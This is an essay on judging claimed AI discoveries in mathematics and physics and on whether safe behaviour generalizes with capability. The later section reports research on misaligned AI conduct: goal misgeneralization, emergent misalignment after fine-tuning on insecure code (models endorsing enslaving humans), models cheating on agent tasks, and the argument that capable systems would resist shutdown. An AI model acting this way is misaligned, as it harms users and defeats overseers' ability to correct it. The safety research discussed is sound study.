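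These discoveries are modest because the prompt supplied the elements, the desired properties and a partial description of the crystal structure, so the model only had to work out the exact formula. Some of the materials may also have appeared in journals before they entered the database. But if the materials were new, the models at least sometimes succeeded at a task that Kimuya and colleagues' third condition rules out.

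The upper limit applies to each statement a model makes, so it doesn't limit a system that makes many statements and checks them. If each proposal independently has a 1% chance of being a discovery, 500 proposals have a 99.3% chance of including at least one. A reliable check, such as an experiment or a proof checker, can then discard the rest. Uzunoglu and colleagues' own models recovered more materials with 16 attempts than with one.

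The theory also excludes anything whose truth the training data already determine, which it defines as obvious. By that definition, a theorem that follows from known axioms is obvious even if mathematicians have failed to prove it for a century. The limit therefore does not apply to discoveries that a system makes by working out the consequences of what it already knows. Much of the work on general relativity between 1913 and 1915 was like this.

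### Why a small model's failure shows little

Vintage models are still too weak for their failures to show much about what leading models could do. A model that has trouble with school science will not derive general relativity, even if a stronger model could. On a set of hard grade-school science questions, Luo and colleagues found that talkie answered 35.6% correctly and TypewriterLM 27.9%, where guessing would give about 25%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size, scored 51.6%.

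The modern twin helps to show when talkie's failure is uninformative. The twin's training data probably include many explanations of relativity. If it still can't reconstruct the theory from the historical evidence, then talkie's failure on the same task is no evidence that discovery is the obstacle. Evaluators should therefore start with discoveries that the twin can at least explain and apply.

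Larger vintage models would help, but they have been slow to appear. Levine and colleagues hoped to release one comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, but there is no sign of it yet. Liu's October list of vintage models still has the original talkie. There may also be too little old text for such models to match today's. Levine and colleagues estimate they can collect well over a trillion tokens, which they think is enough to match the original ChatGPT of 2022. Developers could also train vintage models on generated logic and mathematics problems, which would strengthen their reasoning without teaching them any later physics, but the developers would have to make sure the problems contained no modern ideas.

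For now, smaller discoveries would make better tests than general relativity. Levine and colleagues suggest a helicopter patent from 1935, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and a 1942 patent for photocopying. With dozens of such cases, from minor improvements to new theories, evaluators could see how big a discovery a model can make and whether larger models can make bigger ones. A success would be much more informative than a failure. If a model as weak as talkie reached an idea from after its cutoff, and evaluators searched its training data and found no leak and no earlier version of the idea, it would be hard to maintain that much stronger models can't go beyond their data.

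## Judging results that no one had found before

A model can't retrieve an answer that nobody had found when its training ended, so a real discovery rules out retrieval more firmly than any test with a known answer. But it is hard to show that nobody had found it. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but GPT-5 had located papers in which other people had already published the solutions. Weil later deleted the post, according to Olson (2025) in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who ran the website the problems came from, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation." According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, "open" on the site meant only that Bloom had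 not seen a solution.

A similar mistake followed two months later. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to solve Problem 333, about sums of sets of integers. Barreto posted the proof on Christmas morning, saying this might be the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question himself in a 1977 paper.

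Such cases are common enough to affect how we should read any new claim. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 problems marked open on Bloom's site. The team solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. So of the 13 problems it could answer, nine already had a published solution. Suppose that ratio holds for the next answer, and that a careful search finds an earlier solution 80% of the time when there is one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that an earlier solution exists is still

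(9 × 0.2)/(9 × 0.2 + 4) = 1.8/5.8 ≈ 31%.

A second, equally good search would reduce this to about 8%, but only if it didn't tend to miss the same papers as the first. The starting odds are much better for a famous problem, because specialists would probably have heard of a solution.

### What else to check

An answer that nobody has published may still take little originality to find. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made, how much people helped, or how closely the solution follows earlier work. An evaluator therefore has to search the literature for the answer, compare the method with earlier work, record the human help, and count the failed attempts.

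Even a phrase in a prompt can help a model. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make the problem seem easier, which supplied no mathematics. In February 2026, however, when OpenAI tried its models on a set of unpublished research problems, its prompt for one of them named the type of argument to use. Anthropic's *LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026) points out that this greatly narrows the search. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but the criticism is fair.

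A good record of human help can also show what a model contributed. The same article describes a new formula in particle physics that GPT-5.2 Pro proposed in early 2026. Physicists had chosen the problem, identified the special conditions worth studying, and worked out the first few cases by hand. The model simplified their long expressions, found a pattern, and guessed a single formula to cover every case. Another version of the model then proved it in about 12 hours.

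An evaluator also has to check that the result answers the original question. Many AI proofs are now written in Lean, a language that lets a small, trusted program check every step. But as SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. In May 2026 another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, count nine formal statements from seven problems, only four of which the agent had unambiguously settled. The answer to one of the others depended on which definition of "density" Erdős had meant.

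### Questions with unpublished answers

Evaluators can avoid much of this investigation by using questions that researchers have answered but not published. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released ten such questions from their own work, with the answers encrypted. They explain in *First Proof* (2026) that they were testing only the last and best-specified stage of research, after someone has found the right question.

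The first round had few rules. OpenAI claimed six correct answers, but according to its *First Proof submissions*, it had chosen the best of several attempts for some problems. GPT-5.2 Pro had also apparently solved some of the problems before their release, so they were probably easier than intended.

For the second round, in May and June 2026, the organizers ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 experts referee the proofs without knowing which system had written them. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one proof that was correct or needed only minor revisions. The organizers had first tried the candidate problems on several models and dropped one problem that a model immediately reduced to a known result. None of those models solved any of the remaining ten. This screening makes the problems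 a better test of originality, but it also means the score probably understates how well AI does on ordinary research questions.

The seven successes differed greatly in originality. Problem 2 closely resembled one that its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had already solved in print. Three systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof to reach the new answer. Two of them kept his diagram labels without citing his paper. For Problem 5, on equations with random terms, one system found an approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. The score gives both problems equal weight, so the difference shows only in the referees' reports.

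*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third round, in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and ProofCouncil, a harness built by academics, solved nine. GPT-6 Astra's seven is not comparable to the seven from the second round, because the second-round figure combined four systems and each round used different problems.

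Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in physics that month. *TheoPhysEval* collects 50 unpublished calculations, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right with web search and 46 without it, in one run of each. Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result using known techniques. One requires moving a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 wrongly used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, while Astra adapted them correctly.

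Some contributors had used AI tools to work out their own answers, so the researchers couldn't rule out that solutions had leaked. But the researchers had initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong, then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. A model reciting a leaked solution would have repeated the expert's error, so Astra must have worked out at least those answers. The result is strong evidence that Astra can adapt known methods as accurately as a specialist, but the problems didn't require a new method, so it provides little evidence about whether Astra can invent one.

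### Work that users have shared with a model

Unpublished work can reach a model if researchers discuss it with a chatbot. Suppose a university team shares an unpublished finding with a chatbot, and the chatbot's developer later announces that its AI agents have made the same discovery. The developer may have trained the agents' model on the conversation, or people who knew of the finding may have steered the agents toward it. The agents may also have made the discovery independently.

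A literature search could not show which of these happened, because the team had published nothing. The agents' instructions and a dated log of their search would help. If the team shared its work only after the developer had finished collecting the model's training data, the model could not have learned of that work in training.

To prevent such disputes, the First Proof organizers asked contributors to the second round not to discuss their problems with any AI system beforehand, except through a service that kept no record of the conversation. This precaution will be harder to take as more researchers use AI in their daily work.

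### Why failed attempts count

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as a selection. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success, but the company didn't disclose how many. That number matters because ten successes in 12 attempts would imply a very different system from ten in 400.

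Adamczewski and Bloom designed FrontierMath Erdős to provide this missing denominator. Before the test, Bloom chose 68 of the most interesting and difficult conjectures still open on his site in August 2026. Each model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help or internet access. It got one attempt at each, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

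The researchers then gave Astra more attempts at most of the problems, often with larger budgets. It solved five problems over all attempts, so its performance can sound very different depending on which attempts a report counts.

| What is reported | GPT-6 Astra's result |
|---|---|
| Only the successes | Five long-open problems solved |
| Problems solved in at least one attempt | 5 of 68 (7%) |
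| Problems solved in the benchmark run | 2 of 68 (3%) |
| Successful attempts across all runs | 14 of roughly 200 (7%) |

Ten of the 14 successful attempts were on two problems. Counting only the successful attempts also understates the cost. Astra's cheaper solution to one of the five problems, which dates from 1931, cost $405, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The benchmark run alone cost about $10,000 per solved problem.

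The benchmark run is weak evidence that Astra is better than the other models. If Astra and Sol were equally good, and only one of them solved each of two problems, Astra would solve both by luck a quarter of the time. The extra attempts make luck a much less likely explanation. Astra solved one of these problems in all six attempts and the other in all four, never spending more than $271, while the other four models failed on both.

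Repeated attempts can also provide evidence about where a solution came from, because a model reciting a forgotten paper would tend to give the same argument each time. Astra's four proofs of Problem 126 seem to contain three distinct arguments. The problem is to find how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs of n different whole numbers. Erdős and a colleague had shown that the count grows at least as fast as log n, and Erdős asked for any faster rate. Astra's three arguments gave rates of n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2). Adamczewski and Bloom caution that they have compared the proofs only superficially, and deciding whether two proofs are really different takes time.

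One verified success shows that a system can find an answer missing from its training data, even if the system usually fails. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) calls such results an existence proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics. Predicting how often a system will succeed also requires counting its failures.

### The unit distance problem

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, nearly every point has four others at distance 1. Each pair involves two points, so the grid has about 2n such pairs.

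A finer grid does better. If the spacing is 1/5, points five steps apart along a row or column are at distance 1, and so are points three steps apart in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point away from the edges has 12 others at distance 1, which gives about 6n pairs. Some other spacings give more pairs, but the gain grows very slowly with n. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that no arrangement could do much better than such grids. Most mathematicians believed him, but OpenAI's model found an arrangement that does much better.

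Several of the proof's ingredients were already known. Erdős's grids use number theory, since counting the pairs means counting the ways to write a number as a sum of two squares. The proof also relies on a deep theorem that mathematicians had proved long before. The original proof is 18 pages long, but Epoch AI notes that a Lean version needed 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive that theorem from scratch.

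The model applied more advanced tools from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the ordinary integers, to this geometric problem. According to Quanta Magazine, nobody had done this successfully before. Making the tools work was difficult enough to impress leading mathematicians. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, "without any hesitation."

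OpenAI published these comments with its announcement, so they were not a random sample of expert opinion. But Slashdot's *OpenAI Claims It Solved an 80-Year-Old Math Problem* points out that the commentators included Bloom, who had rebuked the company in October. Later work by other mathematicians is better evidence than praise, because a trick that works only once may be a lucky find, and solving other problems with a method shows that it contains an idea people can use. Other mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and a group of four that included Bloom used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture.

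### The Jacobian conjecture

The second case is unusual because anyone who knows some algebra can check the answer, yet experts still can't fully explain it. The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which in three dimensions turn three numbers into three others by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, nearby inputs all give different outputs, so the map is reversible near that point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map is reversible.

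In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with Claude Fable 5, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. The determinant of this map is −2 everywhere, but the map sends three different inputs to the output (−1/4, 0, 0):

(0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

You can't tell from the output alone which input produced it, so the map is not reversible. The third number in the output, for example, is 2x − 3x²y − x³z. For the second input, this gives 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, as required.

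The mathematician Terence Tao argues in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that blind search would have been very unlikely to find the map. The map's formulas have degree 7, so the determinant could have degree 18. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 of its coefficients must be zero (the post gives 1,299). The three formulas have only 360 coefficients to adjust, so a typical attempt will fail.

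Tao then rebuilt the map from familiar parts, starting with the multiplication of polynomials. Consider

(t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) = t³ − 6t² + 11t − 6.

This cubic can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one in three ways, depending on which of the three brackets is the linear factor. A map that multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one therefore sends three different inputs to the same output. But the map is locally reversible. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots stay close to 1, 2 and 3, so someone who knows that the linear factor's root was near 1 can still tell which factor it is. One extra condition rules out doubling one factor and halving the other, and ensures that the two factors never share a root.

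This gives a map that is reversible near every point but not as a whole, which is what a counterexample needs. But its inputs form a curved, four-dimensional space, while the conjecture concerns ordinary flat space. Tao shows that one kind of three-dimensional slice, chosen correctly, is ordinary space in different coordinates. He calls this a miracle and says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Phuong took a different approach in *Jacobian Conjecture*, but their explanation was also incomplete. They could explain which combinations of variables appear in the map, but not the numbers in front of them.

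Multiplying polynomials and tracking their roots were both well known. Tao's version of the counterexample combines them into a map that is reversible locally but not as a whole. The new discovery was that the right slice is equivalent to flat space, although it doesn't look like it.

But Tao worked backward from the answer, so his account doesn't show how Fable 5 found it. The model might have noticed this structure, or it might have tried many formulas with helpful symmetries until one worked. The human contribution is also unclear. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Fable with work leading to the map. The paper's computer check confirms that the counterexample is correct.

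Larger results followed in the fall. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and proofs that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI also released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and that mathematicians were still trying to digest the papers in November.

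### Search with a checker, or new ideas

One interpretation of these discoveries is that AI systems search through combinations of known techniques and use a reliable checker to discard the failures. Price did roughly this by hand. He asked a chatbot for a solution, had a fresh copy look for errors, and repeated the process until the proof seemed sound. Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI did best on problems similar to ones already in the literature. Some famous problems also turned out to have easy solutions. For example, Astra used a surprisingly short counting argument to prove Erdős–Sós, the 1962 conjecture that a network with enough links must contain every branching pattern of a given size.

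The other interpretation is that the systems sometimes produce new ideas. The unit distance proof is the best evidence for this, because experts had studied the problem for 80 years without making those tools work, and the method was then useful elsewhere. The novel argument in First Proof's Problem 5 is also evidence, since the system could have used a more standard approach.

The two interpretations overlap, because people also make discoveries by combining known techniques. Adamczewski and Bloom note that even a famously hard problem may need only a small change to an existing method, and that experts can take a long time to tell such a change from a significant new idea. They don't yet know how Astra's hardest proof, of Problem 571, relates to the large body of earlier work on that problem. The difference still matters for prediction, because if systems mainly search, their discoveries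 should stay concentrated where answers are easy to check and the necessary techniques already exist.

So far, the pattern fits search somewhat better. Chandra and colleagues observe that AI agents have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, despite solving nearly every well-defined calculation. They think agents are poor at choosing interesting questions and at switching to a simpler problem when the original is too hard. But their evidence is mostly personal experience, and physics, unlike mathematics, needs experiments to test its theories.

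Developers could learn more from their own logs. If the decisive step in the unit distance proof appeared only after thousands of failed approaches, the result depended largely on search and checking. If it appeared early and in several independent runs, the model had probably identified the approach as promising. A log of only the successful run isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

Evaluators could also give an older model the key idea of a proof and see whether it can finish the rest. For example, they could tell GPT-5.6 Sol the main idea behind Astra's solution to Problem 126, provided Sol's training data contain no account of that solution. If Sol succeeds, Astra's advantage was probably in finding the idea. If Sol still fails, Astra may be better mainly at carrying out long arguments. Running this test on dozens of discoveries would show which of these abilities improves faster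 from one model to the next.

A more demanding test would take away the known techniques. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a proposal by the mathematician Peter Sarnak called the AlphaZero Test, in which a theorem prover receives only an elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, with no outside data or theory. The conjecture concerns the infinite product

x(1 − x)²⁴(1 − x²)²⁴(1 − x³)²⁴…

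When this is multiplied out, the coefficient of xᵖ, for any prime p, has absolute value at most 2p^(11/2). For p = 2, the coefficient is −24 and the bound is about 90.5. Pierre Deligne completed the proof in the 1970s, using theory that mathematicians had spent decades developing.

This wouldn't be a fair test of today's language models because their training data includes that theory, so someone would have to train a system on elementary mathematics alone. If that system proved the conjecture, it would be hard to explain the proof as the result of a search over known techniques, because the system would have had so few to search. A failure would show little, since no person has proved the conjecture without advanced theory either.

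## Whether safe behavior carries over when abilities do

A system that can solve problems its training did not contain can also end up in situations its safety training did not cover. Safety training is the part of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and accept human oversight. It covers far fewer situations than pretraining, so a situation can be within the pretraining distribution and still be out of distribution (OOD) for safety training. Safety tests also leave gaps, because developers can test only the situations they think of.

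In an unfamiliar situation, a system may stop working. Or it may stay competent but pursue an aim its developers didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This is potentially much worse, because a system that is still capable can do far more damage.

### A coin that moved

The clearest demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on computer-generated levels. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably.

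The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, "go right" and "go to the coin" had earned exactly the same rewards, so the rewards favored neither aim, and going right was apparently easier to learn.

The researchers made the wall permeable to rule out that the agent was heading for it. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. Yet the critic, which estimates how much reward to expect, gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference, so the critic and the part of the system that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

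A success rate can hide this kind of failure. In a later version of the experiment, described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, which sounds like partial success. But a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since a player crossing the level often hits the coin by accident. The trained agent closed only

(59.13 − 55.50)/(100 − 55.50) ≈ 8%

of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score, and it may owe even that to its skill at staying alive.

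Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of the training levels made agents pursue the coin much more often, and larger shares helped further. The original training levels already varied a great deal in layout, but the training data also had to include levels where the coin was somewhere other than the end.

A few such cases won't always be enough. In a maze game, researchers placed cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner. Agents kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner didn't always lead to the cheese.

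### A question about the number 6

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found a similar failure in Gopher, an old language model with 280 billion parameters. Their prompt included an instruction to answer once every value was known, and ten worked examples of evaluating an expression such as j + o − 6 by asking the user for the unknown values. Every example had exactly two unknowns. Gopher also did well with one or three, but with none it asked a needless question. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the correct answer. It could do the arithmetic, but it had learned to ask at least one question first.

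This mistake is harmless, and a modern model would probably not make it. The study's definition is more useful. It counts a failure as goal misgeneralization only if the model can do what the developers intended, for instance after a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. Another example shows why this condition matters. An agent had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they instead gave it a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it skillfully followed that partner and kept losing points. Only the second failure was goal misgeneralization.

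According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a more capable agent should get stuck less often because it predicts the effects of its actions more accurately. But if it judges those effects in a biased way, better predictions will help it pursue the wrong goal.

### The argument that abilities generalize further

Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that failures of this kind will accompany the largest gains in ability. He expects some AI system to generalize so far beyond its training that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without much practice in them. He predicts a "sharp left turn", in which the system's abilities carry over to these fields but its alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intended, does not.

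The argument depends on a difference between abilities and aims. Many kinds of training teach the same general lessons about accurate thinking and effective planning. These lessons share a simple logical structure, so a system that learns some of them will tend to learn the rest. But good planning serves almost any aim, so becoming a better planner doesn't move a system toward the aims its developers want. Most aims also give a system a reason to avoid being shut down, so Soares expects greater ability to erode trained restraints.

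His main example is evolution. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, but it did so by giving people desires for food and sex. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they did not adopt it as their overriding goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a later essay from the AI company Goodfire, adds that evidence from the world can correct a model's mistaken beliefs but not its unwanted desires. Suppose flawed data teach a model that the answers to logarithm problems almost always start with 2. A bridge design that relies on such an answer will fail in simulation, so the model can notice and correct the error. But if flawed data teach the model to be kind and also to make users depend on it, no experiment will show that the desire to make users dependent is mistaken.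 Whether the model tries to change that desire depends on its other desires.

### Replies from Pope and Millidge

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that AI training works very differently from evolution. Natural selection adjusts genes once per generation, while a brain learns constantly. At two updates per second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years. Most animals lose nearly all of this learning when they die. If human culture preserved even one part in 10,000 of it, people would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution could. AI developers don't throw away learning on that scale, so they have no comparable sudden gain to make by preserving it.

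Pope also rejects the condom example, arguing that each modern person's brain learns its desires from its own surroundings rather than carrying them over from the ancestral environment. People today therefore resemble a new training run more than an old model in a new setting.

These points weaken the analogy a good deal, though *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* replies that explaining one episode in human history is no reason to discard evolution as evidence. Soares's claim that planning ability doesn't favor any particular aim also doesn't depend on the analogy. To counter that claim, Pope lists eight alignment techniques and eleven technical advances that made models more capable, and predicts that none of the 88 combinations will interfere catastrophically. He recommends measuring this. But the advances on his list are modest compared with the jump Soares has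 in mind.

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, Millidge (2024) argues that values should generalize better than abilities, because judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. The reward models that score answers during training can be small additions to a much larger model. Human writing also discusses values extensively, so a language model learns about them while learning to predict text. And a system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad, but it can't make up for a missing ability just by being cautious.

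Millidge makes a good case that capable models will understand human values. Soares doesn't deny this, and he predicted that models would become good at answering moral questions, but said in advance that this would not reassure him. The main question is whether a model's understanding of values will determine what it does. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* similarly distinguishes between how well a model can explain an action's consequences and how much those consequences influence its choice. A model may describe a safe procedure correctly when asked, but give it little weight after spending a long time trying to get past an obstacle.

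CoinRun is some evidence against Millidge's view, since the critic misjudged the situation as badly as the rest of the agent. But the critic was trained on only one game, while a language model is trained on a vast amount of text about what people want. Millidge also acknowledges that a system trained to maximize a reward model's score may find flaws in the reward model.

*"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes some of the disagreement to how much autonomy or supervision each side assumes a system will have. If people keep checking and correcting a system, they provide an outside standard for its aims, but that standard is much weaker for an autonomous system working on problems its supervisors can't follow. The review's conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

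### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

Later experiments show that training can change a model's behavior in areas far from the training data. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks with insecure solutions. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the resulting model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to coding, compared with 0% for the original model. Some of its answers suggested that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

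The 20% figure exaggerates how often it happened. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the figure comes from eight questions the original team picked afterward because the answers were interesting. The rate was 6% on the 48 questions the team had chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. As a control, they compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code, since any fine-tuning can weaken safe behavior. They asked the models to complete neutral sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote that the speaker would "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

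The effect appeared in GPT-4o, but only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it in both of their training runs. Three others showed it in one run. The two consistent models both have more than 200 billion parameters, which would be a bad sign for today's largest models if the pattern holds. The training data also matters. Schreiber and Goldstein cite earlier work in which Qwen3-32B became misaligned after training on medical data (at a rate of about 42%) but not after training on insecure code.

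The researchers also found that misalignment developed late in training. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the model had learned 93.3% of the coding task by step 8 of 40, before the misalignment appeared. Across the seven affected runs, stopping early preserved an average of 93% of what the model had learned. Stopping early is useful but doesn't guarantee safety, because the researchers counted a model as safe when they found no statistically significant difference from its control, and a small difference could remain.

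Emergent misalignment is also less random than it first seemed. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked whether they could predict where it would appear before doing any harmful training. They recorded a model's internal activity on each test prompt as a list of numbers, a, and its average activity on the prompts in the harmful dataset, c. They then calculated

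distance = 1 − (a · c)/(|a| |c|),

which is 0 when the two patterns point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts that had been closer to the harmful data. The average correlation was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean that distance predicted the order perfectly. Before fine-tuning, there was almost no correlation.

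The correlation is probably weaker for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the layer of each network that predicted best. Still, they found the pattern in many layers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that a model's activity before narrow fine-tuning could help predict its alignment scores afterward.

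Li and colleagues found that training data with the same content caused much less misalignment when it was written as code than when it was written as advice. They also found that the internal pattern associated with misalignment differed between datasets. When they took the pattern found in a model trained on insecure code and suppressed it in a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned. A monitor that checks for a single internal sign of misalignment could therefore miss other kinds.

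These results support Pope's claim that training a model to act in a certain way mainly affects how it acts in similar circumstances. This is only partly reassuring, because if harmful training has less effect in very different circumstances, safety training may too, and those are the circumstances where developers most need safety training to work.

### Whether good conduct spreads as well

OpenAI tested this in two studies in 2026, with different results. For *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March, researchers trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AI systems behaving well, another on the same number about AI systems behaving badly, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

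| Test | Difference between the three models |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions similar to the documents | Clear, in the expected order |
| Conversations | Mostly none between the "good" and "bad" copies |
| Agent tasks, such as coding problems that can be passed only by cheating | None that was significant on average |

The effect of training on documents about good or bad AI behavior faded as the tests became less like the documents. In one conversation test, the model trained on documents about bad behavior behaved better than the one trained on documents about good behavior. The experiment left out ordinary safety training to isolate the documents' effect, so it doesn't show that safety training fails on agent tasks. Training on stories about a well-behaved AI is also quite different from rewarding a model for behaving well.

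In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* that they had mixed a small number of realistic conversations into a model's reinforcement learning and rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. The model did better than a comparison model, trained with the same amount of computation, on 44 of 53 other evaluations, including tests of deception and cheating. When the conversations covered only health, the model's conduct also improved in other fields. When they excluded health and science, it still improved on health.

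This is good evidence against the idea that trained restraints never generalize beyond the training data. But many of the 53 evaluations measure related things, so they aren't 44 independent confirmations. The team also found that the model was harder to corrupt with harmful fine-tuning, but the comparison model in that test had received no reinforcement learning, so the benefit may not come from the rewarded traits.

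Training on the same behavior can also lead to different values. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were supposed to follow, then fine-tuned them on examples of good behavior. Two models fine-tuned on identical examples could end up with different values if their documents described different principles. This resembles CoinRun, where the rewards fit two aims equally well, except that here the developers could influence which values the model learned. The method also substantially reduced misaligned behavior in agent tasks.

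None of these studies tests the sudden, very large gain in ability that Soares describes. The March study comes closest, because its models became better at reasoning after reading the documents. During that training, they also behaved better on almost all the conversation tests, which fits Pope's forecast better than Soares's. But *Selective Generalization* found a consistent trade-off between gaining capabilities and keeping alignment, and adding alignment examples to the training data did not solve it.

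Soares expects alignment scores to improve until the sharp left turn, so good results on today's models would not surprise him. That makes his prediction hard to test in advance, as he admits. The experiments better support a narrower conclusion, that safe behavior can carry over widely but developers can't yet tell how far from the training data alone.

### Conclusions that no training document states

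A model may also change its behavior because of something it has worked out from facts scattered through its training data, without seeing those facts at test time. This is called out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes the experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that introduced the idea. They fine-tuned a model on descriptions of fictional chatbots, including one called Pangolin that speaks German. When they later prompted the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the prompt did not mention the language.

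Treutlein and colleagues (2024) found that models could also combine clues that were not enough on their own. Suppose one training document places an unnamed city about 340 kilometers from London, another places it 880 kilometers from Berlin, and a third 1,050 kilometers from Madrid. Each distance fits a circle of places, but together they point to Paris. A model that learned this could answer questions about the city's food or language, even though a search of the training data for "the unnamed city is Paris" would find nothing.

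Out-of-context reasoning therefore limits what developers can achieve by filtering data. Even if they delete every document that explains a dangerous method or describes a safety test, the model may still infer that information from the remaining documents.

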